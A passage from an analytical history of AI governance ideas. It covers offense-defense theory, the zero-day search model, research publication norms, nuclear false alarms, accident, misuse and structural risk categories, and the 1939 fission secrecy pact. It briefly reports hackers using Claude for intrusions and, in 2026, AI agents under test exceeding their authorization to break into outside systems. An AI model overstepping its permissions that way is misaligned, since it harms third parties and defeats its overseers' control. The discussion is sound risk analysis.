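| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states have to behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | The security dilemma is milder, and careful states can be safe together. This describes most of history. |
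| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. An example would be missile submarines that the enemy is able to hunt down. | Doubly stable. An example is missile submarines that nobody can find. |

Jervis put nuclear missiles in the safest category. Nothing can protect a city from them, but he argued that the certainty of retaliation serves the same purpose as a strong defense. Missiles on submarines were then too inaccurate to destroy most military targets and could not help find other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without weakening the other's ability to retaliate.

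Beliefs about the offense-defense balance matter as much as the balance itself. By 1914 trenches and machine guns had given defense an overwhelming advantage, but Europe's leaders remembered Bismarck's quick, easy victories and expected whoever moved first to win. Jervis thought Europe could have been in the doubly stable situation in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood their own weapons.

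### Can anyone measure the balance?

Experts have misjudged the offense-defense balance in peacetime more than once. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts first concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given defense the advantage again. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to say which view was right.

Scholars disagree about how to measure the offense-defense balance. Sean Lynn-Jones defined it as the ratio of attacker to defender spending that an attacker needs to win, so if $3 million of offense just defeats $1 million of defense, the balance is 3 to 1. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann compared the cost of the attacker's forces with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Stephen Van Evera suggested using the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources. These measures can give different results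 for the same pair of countries.

A deeper objection is that weapons may not determine the offense-defense balance. Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, argued that the balance depends mainly on the strategy and tactics that armies choose, and reported that a theory built on those choices explained the evidence better than one built on technology. Lieber, in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railroads, improved artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. He disputed the usual view that some of these inventions favored attack and others defense, and found that beliefs about the balance had little effect on the likelihood of war. If Biddle is right, a forecast of AI's effect on the balance has to include how armies will choose to use it, which is harder to predict than the technology.

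### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found another problem with the definitions. Lynn-Jones's ratio implies that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million just overcomes $2 million, which need not be true. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little, because an enemy can go around the wall. With twice the money, it can wall off the whole border. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian frontier partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap.

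Their main example for AI was the search for zero days, which are software flaws that the software's makers and users do not know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four of them in the Windows operating system. Suppose a program contains N flaws. An attacker searches with effort A and a defender with effort D, in units that each turn up one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero days is

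S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero days for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
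| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, and the attacker can use almost everything it finds. As both search harder, they increasingly find the same flaws. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first, but help the defender once each side is finding more than half of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

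In a ground invasion, similarly, the attacker concentrates its troops at a few points, while the defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its troops along the whole front. When armies are small, the front is thinly held and surprise helps the attacker. But only a limited number of troops can fight effectively in one place. If the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at a point, the defender is safe once it can hold every point at half the maximum density. Germany was far from able to do this in 1944, when an Allied deception campaign made it spread its forces among many possible landing sites. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that much larger armies on both sides would have made the Normandy landings harder.

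The pattern requires that defense work wherever the defender has completely covered a point, and that the defender can eventually cover every point. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. In the standard model Garfinkel and Dafoe use, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits its target and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If P is 0.8 and every surviving missile hits, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce two hits, and 100 against 100 produce 20. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they covered every point. Defensive drones might be able to cover every point, since they can hover and attack several targets in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe were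 far from certain. Nobody was known to be developing an armed swarm at the time.

"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019) argued that AI makes the effects of greater investment in attack and defense more important because software is cheap to copy and run. A better tool for finding software flaws works like a larger budget for everyone who has it. The paper predicted that automation would favor attackers at first, and would later favor defenders only if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers added new ones.

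The model assumes that the two searches are independent, that no new flaws are added during the search, and that a flaw is gone as soon as the defender finds it. The first assumption favors attackers, because they would gain little at any level of effort if both sides used similar tools and found the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automation might increase this overlap. The third assumption favors defenders, since in practice somebody has to write the patch and millions of people have to install it.

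Garfinkel and Dafoe declined to say what the pattern means for war, because scholars dispute whether an advantage for attack makes war more likely. James Fearon, for example, has argued that such an advantage makes the outcome of a war less certain, which could discourage cautious leaders from starting one. Dafoe later returned to the question in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024), which models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defense has a strong advantage, because small arsenals are enough to keep the peace. A strong advantage for attack makes war likely but also quick and small. The states do worst in between, when they need heavy arms to deter each other. A shift from attack toward defense could therefore make them worse off before it makes them better off. The model concerns wars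 between armed states, so it is only suggestive for cyberattacks, which happen constantly without starting wars.

### When publishing research helps attackers

Dafoe's next paper on the subject was about scientific knowledge instead of weapons. OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay releasing its full GPT-2 language model had started an argument about whether researchers should publish work that others could misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether a given publication helps people who want to cause harm more than people trying to prevent it, and listed the factors that determine this.

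For attackers:

- **Whether they would get the knowledge anyway.** They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another.
- **Whether they can use it.** They have to notice the research and understand it, and they may need money or skills that the publication does not supply. Some defensive work also helps them directly, as when the design of a detector shows how to evade it.

For defenders:

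- **Whether they already know.** A warning is redundant if the danger is obvious.
- **Whether they can use it.** Knowledge of an attack may not be much help in building a defense.
- **How many more people will work on a solution** because of the publication.
- **Whether a good solution exists.** Some weaknesses are built into the way a system works.
- **What it costs to spread the solution.** A company can change its own website in an afternoon, while a new kind of lock has to go into every door.

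Researchers often defend publication by arguing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this argument because if every group used it, nobody would withhold research. They told researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

A publication most helps people who can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific idea mostly helps strong groups that were already close to it. Working code helps weaker groups, and a trained model helps anyone who could not afford to train it. A team can therefore change who benefits by publishing its ideas but withholding its model.

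Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually warn a software company about a flaw and then publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe agreed that this generally works for software. Somebody else will probably find the flaw anyway, and a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely, and reaches users through automatic updates. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is even less like software, since a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

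AI misuse, they argued, often exploits people's habits, which are harder to change than code. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the way people recognize one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects synthetic speech would help only if somebody monitored the calls, which is expensive and intrusive and produces false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to avoid detection. In tests of Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, the articles that slipped past its own detector were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector trained on many of them.

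Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of open research, so their conclusion is not a general argument for secrecy. They also chose examples to illustrate their argument and did not count how often each factor made publication help or harm security.

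### Software flaws since 2025

AI has since become good at finding software flaws, which connects the two papers. In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote that people consistently found flaws that automated tools missed. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which competing systems searched widely used open-source software without human help. They found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, patched 43 of them, and also found 18 real ones.

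Attackers use the same kind of system. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organizations. It said the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and a small number of the intrusions succeeded, though the model's output also included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic's account covers only what it could see on its own service.

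Each of these cases measures only offense or only defense, since the contest had no attackers and Anthropic's report gives no figure for the attacks that similar tools prevented. Even so, the contest suggests a correction to the 2019 model. The competing systems patched about four in five of the planted flaws they found. If defenders in the ten-flaw example found all ten but fixed only that share, an attacker who also found all ten could still use two instead of none. The share fixed in real software is likely to be lower, because many owners install patches late or never. But the model also leaves out an advantage for defenders, who can search their own code before they release it.

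In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe warned against comparing the publication of AI research to the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. For software, that comparison may fit AI better now than it did then, because people can patch the flaws that AI systems find. Their warning still holds for impersonation and fraud.

### Predictions or questions?

The theory makes some predictions about AI. Larger salvos on both sides should favor the attacker in missile combat, and if everyone has similar tools for finding software flaws, fewer flaws should stay secret. Both predictions could be proved wrong, which makes them more useful than a general claim that AI favors attack.

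The prediction that attracted most interest is weaker, because it doesn't say when the advantage shifts from attackers to defenders. A wave of successful attacks would fit the model's early stage, and a quiet period would fit its late one. To locate the shift, researchers would need to know how many flaws remain in the world's software, how much the two sides' discoveries overlap, and how quickly programmers add new flaws. Undiscovered flaws can't be counted directly, but researchers could estimate their number from how often separate teams find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) themselves presented the effect of AI on security as an open question in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, a shorter essay published that December.

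Jervis's other variable, whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, got less attention in these papers, though it may be more relevant to AI and requires less measurement. A program that searches for flaws is the same whether its owner means to repair them or exploit them, so rivals can't infer a government's intentions from its purchase of one. These tools therefore belong in the top row of Jervis's table, whichever side has the advantage. A government could still show restraint by reporting the flaws it finds to the software's makers, because it would then give up the chance to exploit them.

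## Accident, misuse and structural risk, 2016–2019

Deterrence and the offense-defense balance are theories about what governments choose to do. But a nuclear war could also begin by mistake, and in the 1980s American scholars began to debate whether good management could prevent that. From 2016, AI governance researchers drew on this debate when they wrote about military AI. Over the same period, the field came to sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, then added structural risk because some of its main worries, including nuclear instability, fitted neither category.

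### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Perrow thought they had acted sensibly given what they could see. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote, as quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019).

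Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), traced such failures to two properties of a system. The first is complexity, meaning that the parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that each step sets off the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely reaches another, while a dam can fail fast, but only in a few ways that engineers understand. When a system has both properties, small failures combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the result a normal accident because such a system will produce one sooner or later, even if rarely. He put nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and missile warning systems among the systems with both properties.

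Perrow also thought that no organization could fully meet the conflicting demands of managing such systems. Staff on the spot need freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires drilled responses under central control.

Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. Suppose two warning systems each raise a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If their faults are unrelated, both will raise one on the same day about once in 27 years. But if one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both systems, this will happen about every three years. When a seal on the space shuttle Challenger failed in 1986, its backup failed too. According to Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, managers launched in cold weather partly because they trusted the backup.

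Another group of scholars, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The leaders of these organizations put safety first, built in backups, let the people closest to a problem act on it, trained constantly and learned from near misses. The political scientist Scott Sagan described this group as believing that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

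### Sagan's test

The two theories make different predictions about nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan chose American nuclear forces as a hard test of Perrow's theory, because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion and no false alarm had started a war. Evidence of a well-run system would have counted against Perrow, but Sagan found a long series of near misses in the archives.

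Several nuclear accidents came from safeguards. In the 1960s, a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs circled near the radar base at Thule in Greenland so that its crew could report whether a Soviet attack had destroyed the base if it went silent. In January 1968, the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the base, American commanders would have lost the radar and the plane together, as they would have in an attack.

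Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells another of Sagan's cases. When American forces went on alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test flight. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, then launched the test missile on schedule. Nobody seems to have considered how a launch from a base with armed missiles would look to Moscow.

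### The false attack of 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. So did screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command center. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD launched ten fighters, and the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president aboard.

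Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, attached to Odom's White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), describes how officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon recognized the false alarm. Within a minute, they noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars and warning satellites, which also reported to them directly, were working normally and showed none. In less than six minutes they had agreed the attack was not real, and they never called the higher-level conference that would have included the president.

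Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still repeat this story, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD was running a simulated attack to test its computers, and the simulation passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

Other details are in dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. In the best-known version, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, was a minute away from waking Carter when his aide William Odom called to say it was a false alarm. Odom's notes from the time, released in 2020, cast doubt on this. Brzezinski may have confused this incident with another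 false alarm, about a supposed submarine launch off Oregon.

Brown found the episode reassuring overall. He wrote that the system had "worked as designed" because people had caught the computer's mistake. To prevent a repeat, he banned connecting the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned.

About seven months later, NORAD sent out three more false warnings, from a different cause. Its computer regularly sent messages reporting that "000" missiles had been launched. In June 1980 some of the zeros turned into twos, and the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip and a badly designed message. Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and that an unrelated fault might cause another false alarm.

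Sagan saw these alarms as normal accidents and thought officials had learned too little from them. Blaming a chip or a careless technician was convenient because nobody then had to ask whether the command system had been badly designed. He also thought the outcome had depended on circumstances, since the officers might have been jumpier if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles or the two countries had been in a crisis. Reporters asked the Pentagon about the danger that Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own. An unnamed official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

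### Petrov's alarm

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the center near Moscow that received data from new Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he judged the alarm false.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives a likely cause. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the background light that might confuse its sensors. But near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight into the sensors. The low viewing angle, chosen to prevent false alarms, had helped to cause this one, much as Perrow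 would have predicted.

Petrov is known as the man who saved the world, but Podvig (2025) argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet Union would not have launched its missiles on a computer's warning. In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order until the country's leaders sent a preliminary command. After that, the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone ordered retaliation. The Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then respond, partly because its radars could not give it enough time to do otherwise.

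If Podvig is right, Petrov's judgment was one safeguard among several, and the most important was that the procedure left time to discover a mistake. In Perrow's terms, the system was more loosely coupled than it looked. It may be more tightly coupled now, because Russian doctrine since 2020 has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that missiles are on their way, although Podvig suspects that the actual procedures have not changed much.

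According to Petrov, investigators of the false alarm tried to blame him instead of the satellites. That fits Sagan's argument that organizations protect themselves when they should be learning. But the Soviet Union also appears to have learned, because the next year it began watching the missile fields with a second satellite from a different angle. This backup worked better than Perrow's theory suggests, since the same reflection couldn't cause a false alarm on both satellites.

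### Can the record settle the argument?

Leveson and colleagues observe that readers can treat Sagan's near misses as proof of luck or as proof that the defenses held. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had been a constant 5 percent a year, the world would still have had about a one in twenty chance of getting through 60 years without one. A record of 60 years without an explosion therefore can't rule out an annual risk of nearly 5 percent.

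They also criticize both theories. Perrow put commercial aviation in his most dangerous group and manufacturing in his safest, but commercial aviation has a very low accident rate and oil refineries have a high one. He admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some industries were partly by their accident rates, which would make the theory circular. His opponents' examples have a similar weakness. Air traffic control is safe largely because engineers designed it to be loosely coupled, with separate sectors and plenty of space between planes, so it doesn't show that good management can make a tightly coupled system safe.

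Leveson and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how a particular system is designed, and that removing a hazard usually works better than adding a backup. Brown's ban on connecting the test computer removed one hazard, though it could not prevent a different failure in 1980.

### Normal accidents in military AI

Paul Scharre brought Perrow's theory to the debate on autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He asked how much damage a failing weapon could do before a person regained control. One of his cases was the Patriot air defense system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A soldier who misidentifies a plane makes one mistake, but a fully autonomous weapon might repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition, and so might every other weapon running the same software.

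Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (2018) covered pathogens as well as AI. After reviewing the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer systems, he expected the American military to lose control of some of what it built. He also argued that technological superiority gives the United States little protection from other countries' accidents, which can spread across borders.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, made the connection to Perrow explicit in a 2018 paper on "normal AI accidents". He argued that even narrow AI systems are often opaque and tightly linked to others, so errors can spread before anyone detects them. In a 2019 article on the lessons of nuclear arms control for military AI, he concluded that assurances of "meaningful human control" over such systems are largely inadequate.

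The near misses support Maas up to a point. In 1979 the officers caught the error because they could check sensors that did not depend on NORAD's computer. Petrov had no such check and had to rely on his idea of how a war would start. If an AI system combined satellite and radar data and showed officers only a single assessment, they might not see the kind of disagreement between sources that exposed the false attack of 1979. A person "in the loop" is useful only with independent information and enough time to think about it. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) recommends studying the 1980 alarms because they are among the few real examples of how people, organizations and information interact in decisions about nuclear weapons.

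CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) adds a problem Perrow did not have to consider. Machine learning needs many examples, and there are none of a nuclear attack. A system trained on too little data may do well in the laboratory but fail when conditions change. Militaries may also tolerate that risk, because accidents are a normal part of their work, even when they are training.

A program that misreads an unfamiliar image has failed at its task. Perrow distinguished such failures from accidents in which several parts interact, so his theory fits networks of military systems better than it fits a single unreliable program. There was also little experience to test the theory on, and Scharre had to rely mostly on older automated systems, which follow rules that people wrote.

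### Accidents and misuse

AI researchers had meanwhile developed their own idea of an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design of AI systems. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its objective did not include avoiding vases, cover a mess instead of cleaning it up because its reward depended on seeing no mess, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while learning. The paper presented each danger as a research problem for machine learning.

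In Perrow's theory, by contrast, an accident can happen even if every designer does a good job. *Concrete Problems* was about the objective and training of a single system, and had little to do with the organization around it. That focus made the problems easier to work on, but it left out the pressures Sagan had found in the Air Force.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), whose 26 authors included Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, covered harm that people cause on purpose. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. Its main argument was that AI could make attacks cheaper. A criminal who writes a personal message to each victim is more likely to fool them than one who sends everybody the same message, but can reach fewer people. AI could remove that trade-off by writing personal messages in bulk. The report also included a scenario in which an attacker packs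 a cleaning robot with explosives and sends it into a ministry to kill a finance minister.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) drew mostly on computer security and the study of dual-use science. It left out dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as a race to the bottom on safety, calling them real and urgent but outside its scope. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had not covered them either, so neither of the field's two main publications on risk dealt with the situation that the 2013 race model described.

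### The structural perspective

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that most analysts divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on one person or system that should have behaved differently. A government using them would try to deter or disarm a malicious person, or to make an engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were interested in cases where changing any one person's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off.

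This matters even without rivalry. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 40 percent. Making one company perfectly safe lowers it only to 37 percent, while a rule that halves the risk at all ten lowers it to 22 percent. Competition of the kind in the race models makes the problem worse.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first example of structural risk was the outbreak of war in 1914. On one well-known interpretation, Europe's railroads helped cause the war. Moving an army by train required interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and it risked being too late if it waited. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still disagree about how important the timetables were, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the case only to illustrate the idea.

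"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" (2019) took its main AI example from nuclear strategy. The fear was that AI could expose hidden missiles and push the state that owns them to escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even though the war itself might not involve any AI.

Existing incentives can also make AI more dangerous. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

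The Uber case fits the theory less well than the other two. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the victim, so by the avalanche test, this death had an individual cause. But the pressure was structural, because it also applied to other engineers and could have produced a similar crash elsewhere.

| | Accident | Misuse | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the harm comes from** | A system behaves in ways nobody intended | People use AI unethically | Technology changes incentives, or incentives distort its development |
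| **Usual remedy** | Better design and testing | Limits on access, and punishment | Rules or agreements that bind many parties at once |
| **Where the ideas come from** | Machine learning and safety engineering | Computer security and biosecurity | International relations, economics and sociology |

The example of insecure missiles, the security dilemma and the idea that two defensive governments can start a war came from strategic studies. The contrast between structure and individual choices came from social science more generally, as did the examples outside security, such as monopoly, job losses and the erosion of privacy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited an arms control agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and an environmental one, the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, as precedents for countries dealing with the side effects of a technology together.

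AI governance research drew less on safety engineering than it could have. Perrow had already argued that blaming an operator hides the causes that matter, and Sagan had described how an organization's interests affect its safety record. If researchers had adopted Perrow's and Sagan's concept of an accident as well as the term, they might have had less need for a separate structural category, at least for cases like the Uber crash.

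### Objections to the categories

Krueger (2023), an AI researcher, argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the split hides the most likely route to catastrophe. He expected companies to deploy dangerous systems recklessly because they would get the benefits while everyone shared the risk. In his view, "accident" makes the result sound unforeseeable and excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that someone wanted to destroy the world, which almost nobody does. He thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change.

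Other researchers replied that "accident" does not excuse anyone. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse companies, because it suggests that no person or organization was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes noted that the official inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted to keep some distinction between accident and misuse, because newcomers tend to assume that the danger comes from a villain using a powerful AI, and overlook the possibility that its makers could lose control of it.

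Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point, but answered that people who hear "accident" will tell developers to be more careful, overlooking the incentives that make them careless. He clarified that he objected to using "accident" and "misuse" as if they covered everything, and Byrnes agreed. Byrnes gave the example of a war in which both sides' AI systems do what their generals want and humanity dies in the crossfire, which is neither an accident nor misuse.

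The structural category has no clear boundary, because incentives contribute to almost any harm. Whittlestone and a co-author, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, therefore recommend treating structure as a perspective on any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, as Krueger did, but one can ask how much a particular risk would fall if the incentives changed. The category can still be defined as the risks where incentives matter most, though its boundaries will be vague.

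This answer seems right for analysis, but it is less useful to a government that has to decide which office should deal with a problem. A commenter on the same post suggested borrowing finer distinctions from the law:

| Legal term | What the person knew | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | A criminal uses AI to defraud people |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow | A company releases a product that it knows will leak customers' data |
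| Recklessness | Knew it might follow | Engineers turn off a brake although they know this could cause a crash |
| Negligence | Should have known it might | A company skips a standard test that would have revealed the fault |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | A system fails in a way that no reasonable test would have found |

The scale addresses Krueger's complaint about excuses because it places recklessness and negligence between misuse and accident. But it measures individual guilt, so it cannot describe a situation like 1914, when, on the railroad interpretation, each government had understandable reasons for what it did.

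### The categories in 2025 and 2026

The categories have lasted, under slightly different names. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads on behalf of some thirty governments, sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks in its first full edition in January 2025 and again in 2026. Its systemic category covers the broad effects of AI on society, such as those on jobs, which is mostly the first half of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe described as structural risk. The pressure on developers to cut corners can affect all three groups of risks.

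Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), which Dafoe co-wrote, is closer to the 2019 article. Its lead author, Shah, had defended the word "accident" against Krueger. The paper divides accidents into misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, and mistakes, where the system doesn't know it is causing harm. The other two categories are misuse and structural risk. The paper defines structural risk with a version of the avalanche test, as harm that changing one person or one system would not have prevented. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, the risks that a company can do most about on its own.

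In 2026, AI agents under test exceeded their authorization and broke into outside computer systems. Their behavior fit the accident category, and the weak barriers around them raised the question of negligence. Any competitive pressure to test quickly would count as a structural cause.

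## Atomic scientists as a model for AI researchers

Governments usually make the rules that bind every developer, but in 1939, before any government took nuclear fission seriously, a few physicists tried to make one themselves by agreeing not to publish their research on it. After the war, scientists of the same generation from both sides of the Iron Curtain met to influence the governments that now had the bomb. AI governance researchers have studied the physicists' agreement for lessons about publishing dangerous work, and the scientists' political organizing for lessons about opposing dangerous uses of such work.

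### The agreement not to publish

Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a process that could sustain one. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two neutrons, each of those could do the same, and the energy released would multiply. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that British physicists disliked secrecy on principle, suspected that Szilárd wanted money from the patent, and thought his chain reaction unworkable. The mechanisms he had in mind at the time would indeed not have worked.

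The discovery of fission in December 1938 meant that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, depending on how many neutrons each splitting nucleus released. Szilárd, then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep the possibility quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the chain reaction would work.

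On February 2, 1939, Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that American physicists might decide to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission experiments but did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French announced that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing, and German troops had just occupied what was left of the Czech lands. Fermi still thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by a majority decision and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

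Szilárd's friends then cabled a more careful plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists agreed to the plan, as did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

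Joliot-Curie refused to join a pact to withhold results from publication. Weart reconstructs his reasons from letters and interviews. He believed in the international fellowship of science. His team also found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep the pact, which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French would lose the credit and perhaps the funding for work on nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. An American press release about the Washington group had also led them to think the secret was already out, though it actually described a different and harmless kind of neutron emission.

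The physicists were in a similar position to the teams in the 2013 race model, since each laboratory had reason to withhold its results only if the others did. Szilárd wanted the Americans to stay silent even without the French. He argued that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join them, because they could read his results while he could not read theirs. George Pegram, who had to decide for Columbia, thought the attempt was hopeless, and nobody found out whether Szilárd was right.

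On April 22 the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is enough for a chain reaction. The British physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government, and German scientists wrote to two ministries. Weart thinks the pact had come "within an inch of success", but that may be generous. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after learning of fission. The pact could have kept the number of neutrons secret for a while, but it could not have hidden the idea of a chain reaction.

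### Censorship by committee

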